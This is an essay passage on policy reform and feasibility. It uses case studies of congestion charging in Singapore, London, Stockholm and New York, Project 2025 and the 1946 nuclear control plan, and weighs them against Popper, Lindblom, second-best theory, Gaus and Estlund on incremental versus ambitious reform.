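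### Singapore, London and Stockholm

Singapore was the first city to charge for congestion, in June 1975, using none of Vickrey's electronics. Drivers bought a paper licence for three Singapore dollars a day and displayed it on the windscreen. Wardens checked it by eye at the edge of the centre during the morning peak. Traffic entering during the charged hours fell by about 44%, well above the government's target of 25 to 30%. Economists had supplied the principle that drivers should pay to enter a crowded area at a crowded time, but the officials who designed the licence did most of the practical work. A 1981 article in the Cato Institute's archive found many flaws in the scheme but judged that it had worked well enough to last. In 1998 Singapore replaced the paper licences with overhead gantries and in-car units, much as Vickrey had described 33 years earlier.

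London's congestion charge began on 17 February 2003, at £5 a day, with cameras that read number plates. The city had studied a licence like Singapore's in the 1970s and dropped it. In 1999 Parliament created the office of mayor and gave it the power to charge drivers. The government commissioned a group of specialists to design a scheme for whoever won the first election, and the group published its report, *Road Charging Options for London*, in March 2000. Ken Livingstone won in May, adopted most of the design and had the charge running in under three years. London is the city that best fits the case for advance preparation, because the specialists knew when their plan could be adopted and who would need it.

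In the first year of London's congestion charge, 18% fewer vehicles entered the zone during charging hours, and delays fell by about 30%. By 2008 Transport for London, which runs the scheme, was reporting delays as bad as before the charge, although traffic entering the zone was still lower. It blamed roadworks and the road space that the city had given to buses and pedestrians.

In Stockholm, coalition bargaining created the opportunity to try a congestion charge. The Social Democrats had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce charges, but they then needed the Green Party's support in the national parliament, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial. The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, rose most of the way back when the charges stopped, and fell again when they returned permanently in August 2007. This pattern is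 hard to explain by anything other than the charge.

Swedish researchers had been modelling congestion charges for years. In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and colleagues compared the forecasts with the results and found the forecasts accurate enough for the planners to have drawn the right conclusions about the design. But the research had not won over the public. About a third of residents supported the charges before the trial, a narrow majority of Stockholm's voters approved them in September 2006, and support reached about 70% by 2011. Prior work enabled the trial to function from the first day, but most of the persuasion came from living with the charges.

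### New York

For decades, New York had considered charging drivers. In the early 1990s the National Academies commissioned papers on road pricing, including *The New York Region: First in Tolls, Last in Road Pricing?* Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed a charge in 2007, and a state commission moved its northern boundary to 60th Street, but the state assembly dropped the plan in 2008 without a vote. By 2017 the subway had deteriorated so much that the state badly needed money for repairs. In 2019 the legislature passed a congestion charge with the same northern boundary, which lawmakers with no interest in Vickrey's theory could vote for because it raised revenue.

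The federal environmental review of New York City's congestion pricing took years. Tolls were due to start in June 2024, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused them, citing living costs. Donald Trump, who had promised to end the scheme, then won the presidential election. About a week later, Hochul announced that tolls would begin in January at a lower rate (Land Line, *Court shuts down Trump's bid to end NYC congestion pricing*, 2026). They began on 5 January 2025, less than eight weeks after the announcement and two weeks before Trump took office. She could act that fast because the cameras were already in place and the reviews were nearly complete, and without them even an agreed plan would not have started before Trump took office.

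Cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at peak hours, with two riverside highways exempt. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state agency that runs the toll and spends the money on public transport, published its results in the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) used Google Maps data to estimate how fast traffic would have moved without the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) extends the comparison into the second year.

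| Measure | Result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering, January to October 2025 | 11% fewer | A baseline from earlier years | MTA |
| Speeds in the zone and on the exempt highways, same months | 4.6% higher | A year earlier | MTA |
| Speeds in the zone | 11% higher | Estimated speeds without the toll | Cook and colleagues |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 | 3.4% fewer | The same period of 2025 | SparkyData |
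| Yellow-taxi speeds | 6.5 mph, the lowest reading | The city's open records | SparkyData |

The entry counts for 2025 and 2026 come from the same cameras, so the further fall in the second year is well established. The speeds are harder to interpret. An estimate of 11% and a rise of 4.6% can both be right if traffic would otherwise have slowed down. The first version of the Google Maps study used Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore for comparison, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. The taxi figure covers only one kind of vehicle, but it is still a reason for caution, because taxis in central Manhattan slowed through the 2010s even though the number of vehicles entering the area has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s.

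The toll raised $468 million after expenses by October 2025 but did little for air quality. The MTA announced in a press release, *ICYMI* (2026), that pollution in the zone had fallen by 22%, but the city's health department found only minor effects (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*). Hardly any of the changes were statistically significant (Spangler, 2026, *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*).

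The toll's legal position was still unsettled on 30 November 2026, with an appeal before the Second Circuit. The federal government withdrew its approval of the toll in February 2025, and New York refused to stop charging. On 3 March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled the withdrawal unlawful, and the government appealed in June. It argues that the dispute concerns a contract and so belongs in a specialised court, and that an agency may in any case reconsider its own approvals (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). In July the Second Circuit rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties (Chiem, 2026, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) counted nine other court victories for the toll by 30 November, eight of them federal.

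On 18 November the federal highway agency offered $100 million for projects to reduce congestion and listed congestion pricing among them, but it soon deleted the mention of pricing, as Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*. Land Line's *Did DOT flip on congestion pricing?* (2026) points out that congestion pricing is eligible for funding by law, but that this administration is unlikely to fund it. Other cities are still interested. Washington has published a study proposing a $10 fee, and Boston's mayor has asked New York for information, according to Boston 25 News' *Could congestion pricing come to Boston?* (2026).

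The four cities support Friedman's claim that policy depends on the ideas already available better than his claim that only a crisis produces real change. Only New York had anything like a crisis, and that was in its subway. In the others, the opportunity came from a new office, a coalition bargain, and a government in Singapore that had decided to act. London and New York drew heavily on existing designs. Vickrey's own contribution is much harder to judge, because other economists reached the same principle and engineers would have built number-plate cameras without him. The 60 years of work by many people plainly mattered, but London might well have had its charge in 2003 even if Vickrey had never moved on from subway fares.

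### Programmes written for a new government

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, prepared on a much larger scale for a change of power. Its *Mandate for Leadership* (1981) ran to about 1,100 pages and made some 2,000 recommendations, arranged by government department, for the incoming Reagan administration. Heritage later said that the administration had adopted or begun about 60% of them within a year. In 2018 it put the figure for Trump's first year at 64% of 334 recommendations. Both figures are Heritage's own counts, and it raises money partly on its reputation for influence.

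The ninth edition, which Heritage published in 2023 as part of Project 2025, came with a database of possible appointees, a training course and a plan for the first 180 days. Trump disowned the project during the 2024 campaign, but CNN found that more than two thirds of the 53 executive orders and actions from his first week in office echoed its proposals. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes the project, tracks progress on more than 500 executive actions that the project recommended, and a group of volunteers tracks about 320 of its objectives. Both found that roughly half were done or under way about a year into the term.

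Those figures are less informative than they look. CNN measured how much of the government's activity resembled the plan, while the trackers measure how much of the plan the government has attempted, so either share could be high when the other is low. The trackers also give a minor rule change the same weight as closing a department, and they count actions that courts have blocked. Heritage wants to look influential and its opponents want to raise the alarm, so both have a reason to count generously. Many of the contributors had served in Trump's first administration and wrote down what he and they already wanted, so his government would have done some of it without the book.

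The programmes very likely did help new administrations act faster. A new administration has thousands of posts to fill and little time to draft orders, and Project 2025 addressed both problems. This kind of preparation is useful for any political aim, and the readers who most dislike Project 2025 are often the ones most impressed by its preparation. A possibilist therefore has to show that a proposal is good as well as ready, and it is better to check that it is good before it can be adopted. The example also gives her another reason to prepare, because if only one side has a plan when the government changes, that plan has no competition.

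### A plan that nobody adopted

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb, leaving safer activities to individual countries. Inspectors would have a simpler job, because any country running its own dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

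Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still held bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs on trust.

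The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans had a detailed plan ready within a year of Hiroshima, when the subject had the world's attention. A better draft might have narrowed the disagreement about the order of steps, but drafting alone probably could not have made either government trust the other.

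### What a proposal can yield without adoption

The clearest benefit is that parts of a failed proposal can be reused. Bloomberg's congestion pricing plan failed in 2008, but its 60th Street boundary became law eleven years later. International inspection of nuclear plants was central to the 1946 plans, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on that work. This second example is weaker, because the agency grew out of a new proposal by President Eisenhower in 1953, and governments could have thought of inspectors without the earlier plans. Much of a proposal may also be dropped, as international ownership of the world's uranium was.

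Designing a proposal can also train people. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority but knew almost nothing about atomic energy when he joined the panel in January 1946. Before the end of the year he was heading the new American Atomic Energy Commission. I think the benefit is real but that Heritage's programmes are poor evidence for it, since their authors would have been strong candidates anyway. Several Project 2025 authors took senior posts in 2025, but the best known of them had held such posts before. Russell Vought wrote the chapter on the president's office and then became budget director, a job he had already done in Trump's first term.

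An unadopted proposal can serve as a standard of comparison. Vickrey's charges would have varied with the time and route of each trip. New York's toll is crude by comparison, because a car pays the same $9 whether it parks at once or circles Midtown all afternoon. Officials can use the comparison to see what to improve when they next change the toll. It is unclear whether any of them has done so, and the increase to $12 scheduled for 2028 keeps the same flat structure.

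The hardest benefit to establish is a shift in what people are willing to discuss. Ideas that once sounded absurd sometimes become ordinary, and their early advocates tend to claim credit. But in Stockholm, opinion moved most once residents had tried the charges, and Friedman himself thought events had done more than books to change the climate of opinion.

### The proposals nobody remembers

Most of the examples so far are proposals that people eventually used or that failed famously. For every economist like Vickrey, there may be dozens whose careful proposals went unread, and they don't appear in histories of successful reforms. A fairer test starts from a list of proposals written before anyone knew the outcomes.

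Vickrey proposed road charging in a 1959 statement, and New York introduced it 66 years later. He had proposed varying subway fares even earlier, and in 1974 he suggested collecting them with magnetic cards. New York replaced its tokens with a card in 2003, so it had the technology for his fares, but it never adopted them and still charges the same fare for a short ride as for a long one.

Saylor Academy's *Milton Friedman*, a standard summary, lists a volunteer army, floating exchange rates, a negative income tax, school vouchers and the abolition of medical licences among the policies Friedman advocated in 1962. The United States adopted the first two in 1973. Several states have vouchers, and the earned income tax credit of 1975 resembles a negative income tax for people in work, but doctors still need licences. The list may overstate his success, because a summary written decades later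 will tend to include the proposals that became famous.

The book lists 14 things that Friedman thought the American government should stop doing. Peacetime conscription has ended, and Congress dismantled most of the transport regulation he objected to between the 1970s and 1995. The minimum wage, Social Security, tariffs, occupational licences, national parks and the postal monopoly all remain, and most of the rest survives at least in part. Friedman was one of the most influential economists of the century, yet only one or two of the 14 proposals have clearly succeeded in 60 years. Even his successes owed something to luck. Governments let their currencies float in 1973 largely because they could no longer defend fixed rates, and abandoning those rates took very little design work.

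*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined a larger sample of 1,779 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each proposed change happened within four years (The Journalist's Resource). When about four in five affluent Americans favoured a change, it had a 45% chance of adoption (also reported by the Systemic Justice Project, 2014), compared with about 18% when only one in five did. Bashir (2015) disputes Gilens and Page's conclusion that average citizens have little independent influence, but that dispute does not affect how often proposals passed.

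For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for about four years. On roughly 60% of the issues, policy did not change. When it did change, the change tended to be large. This fits Kingdon's picture of long periods with no change and short periods with a lot of it.

Both 18% and 40% are probably too high as base rates for the car-free city. Pollsters ask about proposals that are already in the news, and lobbyists work on issues that someone is already paying them to work on, so a new idea that few people have heard of would appear in neither sample. Baumgartner's figure also counts any change of policy on an issue, including changes that a given advocate had opposed. Both studies cover the American federal government over a few decades, and a city council may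 behave differently.

The time limit, by contrast, makes a proposal's long-term chances look smaller than they are. A study that followed road pricing for four years from 1959, 1965 or the defeat of Bloomberg's plan in 2008 would have recorded a failure each time. A proposal with a small chance of adoption in any four years may have a fair chance over 40, if somebody keeps it up to date.

Neither study separates proposals that had a finished design from those that were only a sentence in a poll or a lobbyist's brief. The planning team therefore cannot use the studies' rates to estimate how much its year of work would add to the chance of adoption, which it needs to know to calculate the value of having a proposal ready.

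## The case for working on reforms likely to be adopted

If a council will probably never close its streets to cars but may well agree to paint bus lanes next spring, many critics of possibilist research would tell its planning team to spend the year on the bus lanes. One reason is that the council is more likely to adopt them. Another comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, who thought people could reliably learn only from small reforms.

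### Small steps that people can check

Popper (1940), in *Ideal and reality in society*, contrasted two kinds of social engineer. The Utopian engineer reasons that rational action needs an aim, so he first settles on a blueprint of the ideal society. The piecemeal engineer may also have an ideal in mind, but he doesn't need one to do his work, which is to find the worst evils and try to reduce them, preferably by changing one institution at a time.

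Popper thought people could agree more easily on evils than on ideals. Those who suffer can say so, and others can see that they wouldn't want to change places with them. But hardly anyone can judge a plan for a whole society. People can therefore vote together to reduce unemployment even if they disagree about what a perfect economy would look like.

Small changes also make mistakes easier to find. If a city changes its fares, parking rules and street layout in the same month and shops lose customers, nobody knows which change to undo. When Popper's opponents pointed out that engineers design whole factories at once, he answered that engineers can do so only because they already made their mistakes on smaller improvements to older factories.

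A grand design also tends to outlast its designers, and if their successors want something else, people have made sacrifices for nothing. Planners who must push through decades of inconvenience learn to ignore complaints, including the ones that would have shown them what was going wrong, and Popper expected this to end in dictatorship.

Popper argued that planners could not know how to rebuild a society because nobody had enough experience of doing it. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, objects that people might gain that experience by trying. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union did try, and that its failure supports Popper better than Popper's own reasoning does. Soviet planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so sofas grew bigger and chandeliers became heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling, a problem Khrushchev complained about in 1957.

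Popper did not object to improbable aims as such. He wrote that people had achieved many things once thought unrealisable, such as civil peace within a state, and that preventing war between states was "not even a very difficult problem". Possibilists could accept most of his argument. Stockholm's congestion charge, for example, looked very unlikely in 2002, but the city introduced it piecemeal, starting with a trial.

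It is hard to say what counts as piecemeal reform. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works. Making a city car-free might count as one change or as twenty-five.

### Agreement without a common aim

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) argued that officials in practice make policy by comparing small changes to existing policy, and that they are mostly right to do so. He imagined an administrator in charge of policy on inflation. The administrator could list and rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets and abolishing all controls. Or he could aim for stable prices, keep one or two other goals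 in view, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. If the result disappoints him, he adjusts the policy and tries again.

Lindblom thought the first method worked only for very simple problems. He called the second "successive limited comparisons". One advantage of it is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. His example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals wanted to extend it to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives wanted to extend it because they hoped this would weaken union demands for private pensions. Congress might have passed nothing if it had first tried to settle what a good society owes the old.

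An official who considers so few options and values will overlook something. Lindblom replied that nearly every important interest has a watchdog, some group or agency that will object when a policy harms it. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that this arrangement often protects society's values better than "any attempt at intellectual comprehensiveness". The reply is weaker for people with no watchdog, such as those who will live in the city in 2060.

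In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that muddling through suits places where present policy is tolerable and both the problem and the means of dealing with it change slowly. A city with slightly crowded roads meets those conditions. But they don't hold where flooding gets a little worse every year, and a city that only compares its flood defences with last year's may fall further behind each time.

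### When half a plan is worse than none

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others is not generally the best remaining option and may make things worse. Because of this result, known as the theorem of the second best, piecemeal reformers cannot safely adopt whichever parts of an ideal plan are available.

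Suppose a bus trip costs a city $6 to provide and the fare is $3. A car trip costs the driver $5 and costs everyone else another $5 in delay. In an economist's ideal, passengers would pay the full cost of a bus trip and drivers would pay for the delay they cause. The city currently meets neither condition.

For 100 commuters, a trip is worth $12 by bus or car, and they take whichever is cheaper for them. Another 30 people make bus trips worth $4 to them, and 20 people without bus service make car trips worth $8. The table shows the trips' value minus their cost to everyone, leaving out fares and charges because they only move money from one person to another.

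| Policy | 100 commuters | 30 bus passengers | 20 drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present prices | $600 | −$60 | −$40 | $500 |
| Full-cost bus fares only | $200 | $0 | −$40 | $160 |
| Road charge only | $600 | −$60 | $0 | $540 |
| Both | $600 | $0 | $0 | $600 |

Raising the fare to $6 ends the 30 bus trips that cost more than they are worth, but it also moves the 100 commuters into cars, where each trip costs $10 in total instead of $6. The city loses $340 overall, even though it has met one more condition of the ideal. The full plan is the best of the four policies, but raising the fare without the rest of the plan is the worst.

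The other half does no harm on its own, so a team that expects only partial adoption needs to know which parts depend on others. It could make the fare increase take effect only once drivers are paying the road charge. Politicians may still separate the two, because they choose the parts of a plan they can pass.

California had a similar experience with electricity. In 1998 the state let the market set wholesale prices but kept a cap on what its big utilities could charge most customers. When wholesale prices soared in 2000, utilities had to sell power for much less than they paid for it, and customers had little reason to use less. Rolling blackouts followed in early 2001, and Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy that April. The half-finished reform was only one cause of the crisis, along with drought and market manipulation.

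The losses can be easy to produce. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) modelled an economy with three equally important goods, where the government cannot remove a 10% tax on the first. If the second good carries a tax of up to 9.6%, abolishing that tax makes people worse off, because they buy too much of the second good and too little of the first. The best tax on the second good is about 4.6%.

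This is also a problem for piecemeal reformers. A council that corrects its fares this year and plans to deal with the roads later makes the mistake shown in the table. But it would probably notice the extra traffic within weeks and could restore the old fare, so checking the results protects it more than taking a small step does.

Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that governments that know too little about such interactions should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, answered that Ng's reasoning starts from an economy that is already ideal in every other respect. Applied to a real economy, the same reasoning would favour leaving everything as it is, and on more realistic assumptions it favours no general rule. A later article, *Theory of Third Best*, argues that useful piecemeal policies may still exist. Lipsey thinks economists can still answer narrower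 questions, such as where to put a bridge to reduce congestion. To do so, they need detailed knowledge of the case, which people who work on nearby reforms are more likely to have.

Ideals can still be useful guides despite the theorem. The philosopher Schwarz points out that people value some features of the ideal for their own sake and others only as means. If more of each intrinsically valuable feature is always better, he argues, the best achievable state may still be the one closest to the ideal in those features. A full-cost bus fare is only a means, so a planning team is less likely to go wrong if it measures progress by how quickly nurses get home rather than by how many clauses of its plan have passed.

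### Near hills and distant mountains

Interactions like the one between fares and road charges are central to *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), by the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus. He treats every possible set of institutions as a place in a landscape, with similar sets close together and the more just ones higher up. Because institutions affect one another, the landscape has many peaks and valleys. If they did not, it would have a single peak, and a society could climb it by improving any institution. With many peaks, a society can be on a low one, where no small change would make it more just, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere.

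The more an arrangement differs from people's own, the less they know about it. Suppose the planning team scores its city at 50. It expects bus lanes to raise the score to 58, with a typical error of 4 points. It expects the car-free city to score 80, but that city requires 25 separate changes, each with a typical error of 4 points.

If the 25 errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the typical total error is 4 × √25 = 20 points. Assuming the total error follows a bell curve, the car-free city then has about a 14% chance of turning out worse than the city with bus lanes. But if the changes depend on one another so closely that the errors are all in the same direction, the typical total error is 4 × 25 = 100 points and the chance rises to about 41%, even though the best guess is still 80. The second case is closer to Gaus's picture, because the interactions that make the landscape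 rugged also let one mistake spread.

The way there may lead through a valley. Halfway through the change, when the city has closed some streets but the new buses are not yet running, it might score 35. Gaus (2018), in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, argues that a society in such a landscape almost certainly faces what he calls "The Choice", between improving what is near and pursuing the ideal. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his description of the first option as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice". Someone who always pursues the ideal has to give up these improvements whenever they lead away from it, even though the peak may not be where she thinks it is.

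Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up the advice as climbing the mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there. The economist Amartya Sen had already argued that people can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing about Everest. In an essay on Gaus, the Niskanen Center sets out the objection that a society that only goes up may get stuck on a foothill. Gaus mostly sides with Sen because he thinks the alternative commits people to making things worse based on a guess.

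The choice between near and distant aims is easier when one step serves both. The team's council might be able to afford either bus lanes or an underground car park, and either might raise the city's score to 58 within two years. The bus lanes would also be useful in a car-free city, while the car park would give the council a reason to keep cars for another 40 years. The council can therefore choose the bus lanes for the sake of the distant aim without giving anything up. Popper would have urged caution, because the further away an ideal is, the harder it is to tell whether a step leads towards it. Distant aims are safest to use when choosing between steps that look about equally good on other grounds.

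A society can make the improvements within reach while a few people study larger, more distant ones. A planning team can spend a year studying the 25 changes without making the city worse off, and it might reduce the error in its estimate, for instance by finding out which changes depend on one another. Desk work will not remove the error altogether, because some of what the team needs to know can only be learned by living under the new arrangements. The team would learn more from a trial in one district.

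Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, observes that the image of mountains has deeply shaped this debate. The image can mislead, for example by suggesting that a reform's value stays fixed as a society moves towards it. In Stockholm, many residents came to prefer the congestion charge after living with it, so an opinion survey beforehand would have underestimated the charge's value.

### Changes that have to come together

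Alexander uses the same image to argue against Popper. He thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything. Some problems are linked, so that solving one affects the others, and reformers can plan for all of them together without planning a whole society. He calls this multifaceted social engineering and accepts that things may get worse before they improve. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal of the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War.

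These examples only partly support him. Both governments acted after great upheavals, which Alexander says made people more willing to accept change on that scale. Popper had also listed health and insurance among the single institutions that a piecemeal engineer could design, so he might have counted much of Attlee's programme as piecemeal engineering. And a planner cannot infer from two successes how often such programmes succeed.

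Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right is a purer case. The country could not try the change with only some of its drivers. It also looked unlikely to happen, since about 83% of voters had rejected it in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it in 1963, and after four years of preparation, everyone changed sides early on 3 September 1967.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, it had to change everything at once, but Swedes had little doubt about what life would be like afterwards, because their neighbours already drove on the right. Gaus's warning applies with less force to reforms like this, where people elsewhere already live under the better arrangement and can describe it.

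### What an improbable project costs

Expert time is scarce. If the city has four people who can model a bus network and two of them spend the year on the car-free design, which the council will probably not use, the bus lanes may open a year late. Passengers would lose a year of faster journeys.

How much they lose depends on who else is working on the reform. Likely reforms tend to attract officials, consultants and campaigners, and if those people would have opened the lanes on time anyway, the team's absence makes very little difference. A twenty-first person may add less to a popular reform than a first person adds to a neglected one. To compare the two, the team would have to weigh a small, likely gain against a large, improbable one.

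Advisers can also lose credibility with the officials they want to persuade. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* recounts Lindblom's point that, with policies such as urban traffic control, an official knows the whole sequence of steps that led to the present policy and outsiders do not, so both may talk sensibly and still find each other unsatisfactory. An official who remembers the council losing a fight over one parking scheme may stop listening when a planner proposes to abolish parking, and may then ignore the same planner's practical advice about bus stops.

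Since this drawback mainly affects campaigning, a team can limit it by keeping its design work separate from its advice on current business. It can also recruit someone who knows the history. But if a small team has one well-known member, officials may judge all its work by its boldest proposal.

Another argument for working on likely reforms is that policymakers can act on the resulting advice. A council deciding in March what to put in its June budget gets no help from a description of 2040. Popper argued more harshly that advocating a distant ideal can become a way of continually postponing action until conditions improve. For example, a council might adopt a car-free target for 2040 because it requires nothing before the next election.

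Backcasting partly addresses this because it ends with a first step to take now, but only if the council can take that step without waiting for parliament.

### Conditions that favour each side

Small steps are the better choice when their results show quickly and people can undo them. Bus lanes meet both conditions, because passengers notice the difference within weeks and the council can paint over the lines. An urban motorway may be a single project, but it fails the second condition because removing it is a major reform once people have bought houses along it. It therefore calls for the long-term thinking that critics of possibilism consider unnecessary elsewhere.

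The case for a large design is strong when its parts work only together, or when present arrangements are bad and getting worse, and it is stronger if another place has already tried the arrangements the design would create. The case is weakest for a design that is new everywhere, takes decades, and leaves people worse off if they stop halfway.

The car-free city has features of both. The districts could change over one at a time, and a district could allow cars again if its residents disliked the result. But the buses, depots and exemptions have to fit together, so someone must design them as a set before the first street closes. If the team can order the stages so that each one leaves the city better off, the council can stop early without loss. The critics could then object only that the team spent a year on the plan and was too hopeful that the council would ever begin.

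## Whether unwillingness makes a proposal infeasible

A council that never begins the car-free plan may be unable to carry it out, or it may not want to. If the city had no money for buses and no prospect of getting any, almost everyone would agree that this made the plan less feasible. People disagree about whether the council's unwillingness also makes it less feasible.

Most moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. In *Utopophobia* (2020), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts this principle but denies that people are unable to do something just because they never will. He would therefore reject the argument that people can't give up their cars because they never will, and so nobody ought to ask them to.

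### Estlund on laziness and human nature

Estlund remarks that he is not going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. An easy act can therefore have almost no chance of happening. On his account, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed when she tried and did not give up. People may be able, in this sense, to meet a demand that they will almost certainly ignore, so the low chance that they will comply does not refute the demand.

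A harder case is someone who can't bring himself to try. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and he would succeed if he tried, so his selfishness does not excuse him. Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill who all plead the same selfishness. If Bill has no excuse, neither do they, even if the queue contains all of humanity. Estlund concludes that a theory of justice can require people to be less selfish than human nature inclines them to be.

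In an earlier article, also titled *Utopophobia*, he points out that even criticising voters as selfish or uninformed holds them to a standard they do not meet. He calls a realism that would forbid such criticism "complacent realism", and doubts that anyone accepts it.

The queue argument works well for rubbish, because each person can take out their own regardless of what others do. A bus network needs many people to act together, so it is harder to say who is able to do what.

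### Success given an attempt

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggest a similar definition: an action is feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success, given that the person tries. They reject defining feasibility as bare possibility, because nothing in logic or physics prevents a person without medical training from completing a brain operation, yet the operation is not feasible for him. They also reject defining it as overall likelihood, because a lazy father who will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper and miss his daughter's hockey game could perfectly well go.

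Suppose the council and residents have a 6% chance of seriously attempting the car-free city, and an 80% chance of succeeding if they do. A city won't become car-free by accident, so

P(car-free) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt) = 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048,

which is roughly the team's 5%. Now suppose a rival plan relies on an untested kind of driverless pod. The council is certain to try it, but it has only a 4.8% chance of working. A forecaster would give the two plans the same probability. On Brennan and Southwood's definition, the bus plan is feasible and the pod plan is not.

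The calculation also shows where more work could help. Perfecting the bus design could at most raise the 80% to 100% and the overall probability to 6%. Doubling the chance of an attempt would raise the overall probability to 9.6%. For the pods, only better engineering would help.

However, if the council would attempt the change only in a year when most residents already supported it, the 80% applies only to such years. The chance of success might be 20% if a court ordered the council to start tomorrow, against the residents' wishes. A team that quotes the higher figure is assuming that neither the council nor most residents oppose the change, so it should say what kind of attempt it has in mind.

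Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule out any proposal that violates them. Soft constraints, such as a city's budget, laws and habits, only make success less probable, so people can use them to rank proposals by feasibility. The car-free city violates no hard constraint. Parliament's refusal to take up transport law before 2031 is a soft constraint, which lowers the plan's feasibility now but may not in ten years.

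Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* defends this account against several objections, including that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false and that claims about what will become feasible later ignore how little people know. Possibilists should take the second objection seriously, because long-term plans consist largely of steps for loosening soft constraints.

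### Obstacles that stop people from trying

Suppose the residents of a poor district could win a bus route if they all attended the council's meetings, but each would lose a day's pay by going. On the conditional account, the route is feasible because they would succeed if they tried. Most people would say that the lost pay makes it less feasible. Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that the account misses such obstacles because it assumes that people try.

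Phobias raise a similar problem. A man with a severe fear of heights might climb a ladder safely if he tried, but he cannot make himself try. Estlund excludes phobias from Bill's case, so he needs to explain why they excuse people when deep selfishness does not. Defenders of the conditional account can answer that the man really is able to climb. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this answer either fails to solve the problem or exposes the account to other counterexamples.

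In *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), Zofia Stemplowska proposes a stricter test. Roughly, an action is feasible if some incentive would make the person likely to perform it successfully. Bill would probably take out his rubbish for $1,000, but the man on the ground might refuse any sum. By this standard, Stockholm's congestion charge trial was feasible even while the Social Democrats promised not to introduce charges, because the Greens' support in parliament was a sufficient incentive.

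In this simple form, the test leaves open whether anyone must be able to offer the incentive. A trillion-dollar grant might persuade the council to ban cars by Friday, but the planning team learns nothing useful from that. It would learn more by asking which incentives the national government, a coalition partner or the voters might plausibly offer.

### When the one who must try is a group

Brennan and Southwood apply their definition to governments and companies as well as individuals. They warn that people who say "we ought to" often have somebody else in mind, and they insist that the agent who ought to act must be the one for whom the action is feasible. This rule is useful, but it doesn't settle what counts as an attempt by a group whose members disagree.

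Suppose the council has 15 members, five of them favour the car-free plan, and it needs eight votes to pass. If "the council tries" means that a majority votes for the plan and funds it, the attempt will probably succeed, so the plan looks feasible. If it means that the mayor proposes the plan and lobbies for it, the attempt will probably fail, so the plan looks infeasible. The same ten members oppose the plan in both cases, but under the first definition they are people who have not yet tried, while under the second they are an obstacle to the mayor's success.

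Much of the dispute about unwillingness therefore depends on whose attempt people have in mind. The plan is feasible for the council as a whole but not for the mayor alone, so telling her only that it is feasible for the council doesn't tell her what she can do.

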